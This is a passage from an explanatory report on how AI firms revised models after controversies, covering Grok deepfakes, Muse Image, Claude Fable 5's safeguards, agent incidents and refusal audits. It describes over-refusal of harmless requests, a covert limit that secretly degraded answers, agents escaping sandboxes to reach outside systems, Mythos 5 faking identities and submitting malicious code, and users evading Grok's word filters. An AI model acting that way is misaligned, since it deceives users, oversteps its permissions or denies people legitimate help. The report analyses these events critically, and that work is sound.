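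OpenAI did not list the controversies among its reasons for closing Sora. The stricter copyright rule may have made the app less fun, but it also suited a licensing business. Disney had agreed to let Sora's users make videos with its characters, but VentureBeat said the deal was reportedly canceled when Sora closed. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) relayed critics' complaint that closing the app did nothing for people it had already harmed.

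### Grok's image editing

xAI had no process for getting permission from the people in Grok's pictures. The most detailed timeline of what followed is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Grok had been able to edit images in public threads since about April 2025, and a new model in July was better at keeping a person's face recognizable. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted.

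Users soon found that they could get past Grok's filters with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss" and produce sexualized images of identifiable women and children. Some of those filters looked for particular words, such as "child", so they had the same weakness as AI Dungeon's blocklist. The @Grok account posted the images people requested in the thread, where anyone could see them, including the person pictured.

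The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images from December 29 to January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined over 20,000 of Grok's images from the week after Christmas and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. The commissioner took no position on the exact number.

X says it began its crisis protocol on December 28. In early January, its safety account threatened "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Journalists who asked about the images received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to PBS. X and xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner disagreed because the companies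 had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

On January 5 the British regulator Ofcom gave X four days to explain itself, RTTNews reported. On January 8 xAI changed the @Grok account, limiting image generation to paying subscribers and trying to block sexualized images of identifiable people.

The first change exposed X to the accusation that it was now selling the abuse, although payment does make users easier to identify. The second change was supposed to stop subscribers from making these images too. But both changes applied only to the public account. xAI didn't extend the block to Grok's private chats on X or to its separate app until January 14, so for six more days people could try the same requests there, in some cases for free.

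Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had become the first countries to block Grok altogether. On January 14, California announced its own investigation, and X announced broader limits. Nobody, including subscribers, would be able to use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. DW reported that X would also block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

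Geoblocking splits users by country, much as age prediction splits them by age. It depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture lives, so users in a country without a ban could still make these images of a woman whose country bans them.

The limits were also incomplete. The day after X's announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block was not yet working. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a June investigation that found sexualized fakes of famous women still on Grok's platform.

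The changes had some effect. By January 13 and 14, close to 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal clothing, down from more than half. That share includes harmless beach pictures, so it is only a rough measure of abuse. X told the commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not give the original number. If the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate was right, half would still be more than 100,000 images a day.

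### What regulators could do about Grok

The Canadian commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was the first of these regulators to reach a conclusion, finding on June 11, 2026, that X and xAI had broken Canada's privacy law. Before the scandal, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualized fakes a "low" risk. It had also decided that the @Grok account needed no separate privacy assessment because the account only gave people another way to reach existing features. Dufresne thought this missed the main danger, which was that @Grok published its images to everyone in the thread.

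Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that its safeguards worked, but they refused. "I can't force them to do it," he said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). He can't issue fines either. The companies did agree to annual outside audits and quarterly reports, and told him they had improved detection of requests to remove clothing. They had also stopped free users from generating images in the main image section of the Grok app. He still considered the complaint unresolved because they had not shown that any of these measures worked.

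Ofcom has more power, since it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it has moved slowly. The duties it is enforcing apply to services where users see each other's content. On February 3 it decided that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which left X as the only target. Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to focus on illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed no findings against X.

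The European Commission had not decided its case by December 3 either. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that X has to assess the risks of its services every year but did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its first three reports. Since December 2, a new EU rule has banned AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or just needed to enforce the ones it had. The new ban may also be hard to enforce. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned shortly before it took effect that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper system for enforcing it.

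Some of the dispute has moved to the courts. In July 2026 the British politician Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The same month, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The lawsuit fits the company's position that its users are responsible.

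### Muse Image

Meta launched Muse Image on July 7, 2026, six months after the Grok scandal. A user could tag another person's Instagram account, and the tool would use that account's photos to put the person into a new picture. Meta did not notify the person, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta excluded private accounts and users under 18, according to FOX 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026). Everyone else had to opt out through a setting. Meta withdrew the Instagram feature three days after launch.

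The actors' union SAG-AFTRA called the default "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment", according to Proton (2026). Meta announced the feature's removal in an update to its launch post. The company kept the rest of Muse Image and still planned to offer it to advertisers within weeks, PPC Land reported.

Meta therefore gave up little by removing the feature, and two problems remained. While the feature was running, people who opted out could not remove pictures that others had already made of them, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). And although Meta no longer fetches strangers' public photos for users, Muse Image accepts uploads, so someone can still save such a photo and upload it unless another filter stops them.

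### The launches compared

| Launch | Default | Who objected | Days to first change | What the change left open | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, characters | Owners had to opt out | Copyright owners | 3 | Exactly how permission would work | Disney license, then closure |
| Sora 2, historical figures | Users could depict them freely | Families and estates | 16 | Everyone except King, unless an estate asked | Closure |
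| Grok image editing | No consent process | People in the images, regulators, governments | About 15 | Private chats and the app, until January 14 | Wider limits, investigations, lawsuits |
| Muse Image tagging | Adults with public accounts had to opt out | Actors, their union, a talent agency, privacy advocates | 3 | Existing pictures and uploaded photos | Meta kept the model |

xAI, the company with the most harmful images, was among the slowest to act, although it could have switched off image editing while it improved the filters. It had stopped Grok's public replies within a day during the antisemitic posts of July 2025. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, so xAI may have had too few people to improve the filters quickly, which would have been another reason to switch off image editing first.

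### Do companies learn from each other's scandals?

One explanation for these repeated failures is that companies fix their own last mistake but don't learn from their rivals'. The order of events gives this some support. OpenAI required permission for living people's faces from the start, and three days later, in October 2025, it promised something similar for fictional characters. Less than three months after that, xAI added a button for editing other people's photos, with no consent process. Meta then chose an opt-out rule for faces, which gave adults with public Instagram accounts less protection on Muse Image in July 2026 than OpenAI had promised for fictional characters. Meta made this choice after seeing both OpenAI's reversal and the reaction to Grok.

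But Meta did leave out minors, whose pictures had caused the most alarm on Grok. It might have learned that from xAI, or from its own scandal in August 2025 over chatbots that flirted with children. Google's trouble with Gemini in 2024 probably came from overcorrecting for a criticism of other companies' image generators. Successful learning is also hard to see, because if a company quietly dropped a planned tagging feature after watching Grok, there would be no scandal to study. A list of failed launches therefore makes it seem that companies learn less often than they do.

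Companies don't always fix their own mistakes. They seem to reliably correct only part of the problem, often just for the person or feature named in the complaint. OpenAI's new rule for characters didn't lead it to protect historical figures, and its pause for King didn't automatically protect anyone else. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), that Meta had "failed to learn from previous experiences" with scam ads, some of which use AI-generated fakes of public figures. The risk had remained largely unchanged through four annual reports. Meta can still contest this.

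Companies may also understand the lesson and take the risk anyway. An opt-out rule gives a new product millions of faces or hundreds of famous characters on its first day, while an opt-in rule means starting with very few. If people object, the company can withdraw the feature in three days and keep the model, as Meta did. Knowing more about rivals' scandals would not change that decision much, but a large fine might. The EU's new ban increases the risk for sexual images, but it doesn't cover putting a stranger's face into an ordinary holiday picture.

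## Claude Fable 5's hidden and visible safeguards, June to November 2026

After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, people complained that it was too restrictive, whereas the main complaint about Grok and Muse Image was that they let people do too much. Users found that the safeguards blocked many harmless requests, and AI researchers learned that the model would quietly give them worse answers on one subject. Within about a day, Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy, but it took much longer to reduce the unnecessary blocking.

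Fable 5 is the public version of a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted, and at launch it went only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic admitted it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal.

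The safeguards then changed several times, for different reasons.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main reason | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with broad visible blocks and one hidden limit | Anthropic's own choice | Most biology questions went to a weaker model |
| June 10 | Anthropic promised to make the hidden limit visible | Researchers' protest | Probably more false positives |
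| June 12 | Anthropic suspended the model | US export controls | Nobody could use it |
| July 1 | The model returned with a new cybersecurity classifier | Talks with the government | More false positives in coding |
| August 7 | New biology classifier | A plan announced at launch | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | New model version | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

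### A paragraph in the system card

Anthropic's launch announcement left out a fourth restriction, which limited help with developing frontier language models (the most advanced models of their time). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company disclosed this restriction only in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Fable 5 would still answer questions on this subject, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". An engineer who asked how to train a large model across thousands of chips might get a worse plan than Fable 5 could have written, and assume it was the model's best. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

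Researchers began protesting within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the restriction "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried that the limits would also make the model less helpful with AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

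Anthropic made the restriction visible but did not lift it. On June 10 it apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Developers using its API would also get a reason for each refusal, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Anthropic said that its terms of service forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude, and that it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in chips and the software that runs them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

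National security was a reason for Anthropic to want a restriction, but not a reason to apply it to Lambert. The rule was meant partly for foreign adversaries, but it also limited American academics because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality.

### Why visible safeguards need to be broader

Anthropic explained why it had first chosen a hidden safeguard in a statement to developers that Willison reproduced. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, "which takes time to get right". It said that hiding the safeguard allowed it to be narrower, so the company could release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

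Suppose someone wants help that the classifier is meant to block, such as making the training of a large model more efficient. If they see a notice whenever the classifier flags them, they can reword the question until the notice stops appearing, and they then know they have reached the full model. They might leave out the word "training", describe the work as a scientific simulation, or split it into five smaller questions. To stop this, Anthropic has to flag the disguised questions too, but some of those look just like questions from a meteorologist who really is running a simulation on thousands of chips, so the meteorologist gets flagged as a false positive.

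Someone probing a hidden safeguard can't easily tell whether rewording a request got past it, so the classifier doesn't need to cover as many disguised requests. Secrecy makes probing slower and less certain, though an expert could still compare Fable 5's answer with another model's.

Anthropic's argument is sound, but it addresses only the number of false positives, not the harm each one does. A meteorologist who sees a notice can reword the question or try another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer might spend a week on a bad plan. The secrecy also affects people the classifier never flags, because any of them could suspect that an ordinary mistake was deliberate.

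Users also can't report hidden false positives, so Anthropic would have had to find them through its own tests, and outsiders couldn't check its claim that there were very few. The company was probably right to make the restriction visible, even though this meant flagging more harmless requests.

The change added to an existing complaint that Fable 5 blocked too much. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model at launch but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic had warned that the change might bring more false positives, so the critics of secrecy got what they wanted partly to the detriment of people who already had that complaint.

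Anthropic could in principle satisfy both groups with a visible classifier that made fewer mistakes, so this was not an overshoot. But it needed time to build one, and it had chosen the hidden safeguard to avoid waiting.

### The government's order and the new cybersecurity classifier

On June 12, two days after Anthropic's reversal and for reasons unrelated to the researchers' protest, the government imposed export controls that forced the company to suspend Fable 5. The government was responding to the report in which Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested the report's findings and concluded that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In its view, the Amazon researchers had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as an extra precaution.

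Although Anthropic thought the evidence was weak, it built a stricter classifier because it could not sell the model until the government lifted the controls. The government lifted them on June 30. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the government had in practice begun to license AI models, although the president's June order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement.

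The suspension also makes it harder to tell how many extra false positives came from making the hidden restriction visible. Anthropic had promised the change for the week of June 8, so users had at most a few days with it before the suspension. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, the new cybersecurity classifier was also adding false positives.

The developer paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many users thought the model had become "dumber" while it was away. An outside benchmarking group took only a day to show that the model had not changed. Instead, the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This is one developer's account, but it suggests that notices don't always prevent confusion. Someone who gives an AI a long programming job may notice a poor result but not that another model did part of the work.

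### Redrawing the biology boundary

Anthropic made its biology block broad because useful and dangerous research can look alike. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. Someone developing a weapon can also describe the work as medical research.

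The company also thought the danger had grown. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer confident this was enough. In one test at launch, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. They did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Scientists use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

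Anthropic spent several weeks on the update it released on August 7. Its staff first rewrote what the company calls the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content. They described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier could distinguish, for instance, a patient asking about a blood test from a researcher modifying a virus. They then asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules.

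Anthropic retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised constitution and checked that it still generally flagged harmful research and dual-use research, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications.

Anthropic expected the biggest improvement in everyday health questions and education, and said healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. By then, flagged biology questions went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so people whose harmless questions still triggered the classifier got answers from a newer model.

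The 85% figure is the reduction in all biology fallbacks, including the ones Anthropic wants, not the reduction in false positives alone. If, hypothetically, 10 of every 100 earlier fallbacks were correct and the new classifier still caught all 10, only 5 of the remaining 15 fallbacks would be mistakes. False positives would then have fallen from 90 to 5, or by about 94%. But if the new classifier missed some dangerous requests, those misses would also reduce the number of fallbacks. A large drop is therefore good for users, but it doesn't show that the new classifier is as safe as the old one.

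The update helped biologists much less than it helped patients. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that people could not yet use Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic narrowed the biology block in August after people complained about it, but it had announced the plan before most of them could try the model. On June 9 it wrote that Fable 5 would use a weaker model for most biology and chemistry questions "for the time being", and that it hoped to narrow all its classifiers as soon as possible. That announcement is better evidence that the change was already planned than Anthropic's statement in August that the broad block had been intentional, which a company could also make to save face. Complaints may still have helped Anthropic find mistakes or affected how much staff time it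 gave the problem. Users waited 59 days for the update, including 19 days when they could not use the model at all.

### Access for verified professionals

A legitimate researcher and a dangerous one may ask the same question, so a more accurate classifier alone could not solve the biologists' problem. Anthropic also needed to know more about the person asking. At launch, it planned to give a small number of life scientists access without the biology and chemistry safeguards, while keeping the cybersecurity ones. This plan grew into the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers approved professionals several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

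Security teams can apply to a similar Cyber Verification Program. By the fall it covered Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both programs as recently expanded.

These programs split users by profession, as OpenAI's teenage version of ChatGPT splits them by age. But Anthropic asks people who want looser rules to apply, while OpenAI has to estimate the ages of users who may want to hide them. Applying is a reasonable burden for a drug company with a legal department but harder for a student or an independent researcher, particularly since Anthropic offers Mythos access to organizations.

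Verifying that someone is a real scientist also can't guarantee that they have good intentions, so Anthropic has to keep monitoring how approved people use the model. In September 2026, the company disclosed that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

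Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 for some security work without joining the verification program, through a product called Claude Security. The product scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. Because the product has a specific defensive purpose, Anthropic presumably needs to know less about each customer than if it gave them the model directly.

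### What the safeguards cost in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Comparing them gave the clearest measure of how much the safeguards reduced performance for ordinary users, because a difference in their scores should come mainly from the safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

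A fallback can also weaken security. paddo wrote that in Anthropic's own attack tests on the new models, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Sending a request to a weaker model limits what the user can do, but the weaker model may also be easier for an attacker to manipulate.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two categories made up nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

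Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the classifiers have become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, not just more lenient. Fable 5.2 still blocks work that users might legitimately want, including most biology research tasks and penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

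### Agents outside their test environments

Fable 5's classifiers mainly restrict what users can ask a model to do. In the summer of 2026, AI companies also had to deal with models taking actions that no one had asked for. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking its own steps, such as running programs or opening websites. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach.

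On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, it disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems.

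That review had covered about 141,000 test records but missed others. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly explains all four incidents. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access.

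The error explains how Claude could reach real systems, but a well-behaved agent should also stop when it realizes it has reached them. A separate July test by the UK AI Security Institute was more worrying. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, and that Anthropic called its behavior severe.

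Anthropic's July review is a good example of a company learning from a rival. Anthropic began it because of OpenAI's disclosure, and within nine days had published incidents that outsiders might never have discovered. This lesson spread faster than those about image generators, perhaps because no company benefits when its agent breaks into someone else's computers.

Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, Pogorelec reported. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

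Despite the low rates, the newer models still sometimes reach outside their sandboxes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task and leaves something useful outside a weakened sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of these cases, though they went on to misbehave much less often than earlier models. Measures that required no retraining, such as describing the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report security holes, made models reach outside up to 96% less often.

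The incidents may have led Anthropic to train its newer models differently, but it may already have been doing so. Before launch, the company had rated Mythos 5's misaligned behavior as low and similar to Opus 4.8's, which suggests that it did not yet see sandbox escapes as an urgent problem with the model. It now runs Siren on new models before releasing them. Opus 5.5 was in use by October, more than two months after the July disclosures, which left enough time for additional training. But companies also work on agent behavior between incidents, and a model released in October might have been in training since before July. A low rate in a version of Opus 5.5 that predates the disclosures would show that the improvement had begun earlier.

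## What incident records and refusal audits measure

The best-known corrections to AI models are the ones journalists wrote about, so they may not be typical. For broader evidence, some researchers have studied databases of AI incidents to see which failures draw a response. Others have repeatedly given models the same requests, whether or not anyone was complaining, and recorded when the answers changed.

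### Which failures draw a response

The AI Incident Database collects news reports about cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The idea came from aviation, where investigators publish the causes of accidents so that the industry can learn from them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 10, 2025. The database's editors had begun in 2023 to tag reports in which a company responsible for the system responded to the incident, and had tagged 163 reports about 48 of the incidents (5%). Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports on those 48 incidents.

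Only 5 of the 163 were official statements that a company had volunteered. They included Microsoft's apology for Tay, Google's statement about Gemini's historical pictures, and a report from the company behind a security robot that had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center. Most of the others contained comments a company gave when a journalist or regulator asked, or reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers. Companies that commented often blamed a supplier or the user.

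Incidents were more likely to draw a response when nobody knew who had built or run the system than when the same organization had done both. Incidents in which one organization had done both made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or run the system made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses. Most of these were deepfakes, and the responses came from outsiders. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the tagged reports followed what parents, the school, the police and lawmakers did. The finding is therefore better evidence of when the public demands action than of when companies act.

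Two other features seemed to matter more to companies. One was whether a regulator already had power over the harm. In seven of the incidents with responses, a company's own system had harmed its users. Authorities held the company to account under existing trade or data laws in three of them. In the other four, the company mostly did little, such as issuing a statement or temporarily disabling a feature. The other was who got hurt. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay insulted the public, but it opened an inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed another organization. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on very few cases.

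The researchers were looking for accountability, so they treated disabling a feature as a minor response. It is one of the most important responses for someone studying how controversies change AI products. The researchers also complain that the official statements did not explain what the company had learned. This seems unfair to Google, which named two separate faults in Gemini the day after it paused the feature. The data were also collected before OpenAI published its long account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

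Popchanovska and colleagues defined a response much more broadly, counting actions by anyone involved, including lawsuits, promises and advice to users. They took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article for each entry, and used a language model to extract the actions each article reported. They classified 6,893 entries, or 71%. The gap between 5% and 71% comes mostly from their different definitions, and neither figure measures how often a company corrects its model.

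The team started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks and added four categories that it lacked:

- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal and regulatory enforcement
- financial and market measures
- avoidance and denial

These additions accounted for 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the database, and more than three-quarters of the classified entries had at least one of them. The earlier list described what careful organizations should do about risk, so it omitted much of what happens after something goes wrong. The new list includes denial because it can delay the feedback that regulators and the public need, and so prolong the harm. The reply "legacy media lies", which journalists received when they asked about Grok's sexualized images, would presumably count as denial.

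Popchanovska and colleagues warn that a reported response doesn't show that anyone carried it out or that it worked. For example, X announced limits on Grok's image editing in January 2026, but reporters found that the limits did not fully work.

### What news reports leave out

Incident databases depend on volunteers and on the press, which prefers surprising and controversial stories. A few people have submitted hundreds of reports to the AI Incident Database, almost all from English-language media, so their interests affect its contents. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. An incident's record could therefore easily omit a correction the company made a year later, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors.

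Incident databases are especially poor at capturing over-refusal. An incident has to involve harm or near harm, and a chatbot that won't tell someone with a headache how much paracetamol to take has usually caused only annoyance. Even if it turns away thousands of people, no single case is very newsworthy. A database built this way will mostly contain complaints that a model was too permissive. It would be a bad place to look for corrections that swing back and forth, because it would tend to miss complaints that a model was too strict.

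News coverage can also make corrections look more common than they are, because a company backing down makes a good story. Suppose chatbots fail badly 200 times in a year and companies publicly correct 40 of the failures, or 20%. Reporters cover half of the corrected failures but only a tenth of the other 160. A database built from this coverage would contain 36 incidents, 20 of them corrected. Someone who studied only the database would conclude that companies correct more than half of their failures.

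The Zurich study of social media companies partly avoided this problem by collecting rule changes from the companies' own documents instead of the news. AI companies often change a model without changing any document, so researchers have to test the model itself.

### Asking the same thing every two weeks

Dai and colleagues used a system called AI Watchman to test whether models would repeat Wikipedia text. It ran about every two weeks in the summer of 2025 and covered 3,121 pages. Wikipedia is a sensible choice because its articles are meant to be neutral and rarely contain anything a company would want to block. The researchers used the same version of each page every time, so an edit could not cause a new refusal.

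GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, which seems to confirm OpenAI's earlier statement that GPT-5 would refuse less. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but it refused about 31% of pages on subjects that are sensitive in China.

Much of the difference between GPT-4.1's and GPT-5's refusal rates may have had nothing to do with politics. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, each model would have refused a little over 1% of the pages. But a model's stated reason is not reliable. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its "extraordinary length and complexity", yet it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

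Some refusal rates changed without an announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Its refusals on related topics stayed fairly stable, and GPT-5 did not change in the same way. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the increase involved at most four. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the ten abortion pages to refusing two. It objected to "potentially dangerous procedural details" in Wikipedia's history of abortion. GPT-4.1's abortion refusals rose to 30% about a week later.

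Language models vary their answers, so a few new refusals could be due to chance. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 repeated 5.6% of the pages on some attempts and refused them on others. To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 several pages another 100 times each. It refused the page on the history of abortion every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It explicitly refused the main abortion page 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the abortion refusals. The Israel result is less certain because it rests on the regular tests alone.

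The researchers can only guess at the causes. They suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to pressure over material that people saw as hostile to Israel, or testing a change on one model. For abortion, they suggest the company may have timed a change to the debate over the Texas bill on abortion drugs. They acknowledge that an unrelated update could have produced either pattern.

The dates do little to show why GPT-5 refused. Texas legislators passed the bill on September 3, while AI Watchman dated GPT-5's first abortion refusals to September 2. Each round of testing takes about ten days and is dated by the day it finishes, so some of these refusals may have happened earlier. OpenAI could have been reacting to the debate but not to the vote. The refusals could also have come from a general tightening of the rules on medical instructions that happened to affect two encyclopedia pages.

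AI Watchman counts only explicit refusals, which is a growing problem because newer models give fewer of them. GPT-5 may instead offer a "neutral" summary, or start repeating a text and stop partway. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. By April it answered the same request with text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", which a simple count would record as one fewer refusal.

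### Opus 4.7 and harmless proteins

A change in refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model has become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in computational protein research. It contains 141 requests for help, in 47 groups of three. The requests in each group describe nearly the same task but concern different proteins. In one group, the user wants to design a molecule that binds tightly to a target. The target is a common human protein in the harmless version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin on a US government control list in the dual-use version.

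In May 2026, 19 models received each request five times, and other models classified their answers. Three of the 19 were successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline requests refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use requests refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

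Based on the majority of the five answers to each request, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same requests. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, of which 21 concerned harmless human proteins and two were borderline.

Youden's J, in the last row, is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Opus 4.7 refused all of the dual-use requests and 76.6% of the harmless ones, so its score is 1 minus 0.766, or 0.234, which is 65% lower than Opus 4.6's.

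A model that looks safe because it refuses most requests can still have a low J. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6% of all requests, more than any other model, but its J was only 0.038 because it refused the harmless ones nearly as often as the rest. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, though it refused fewer than half of the requests.

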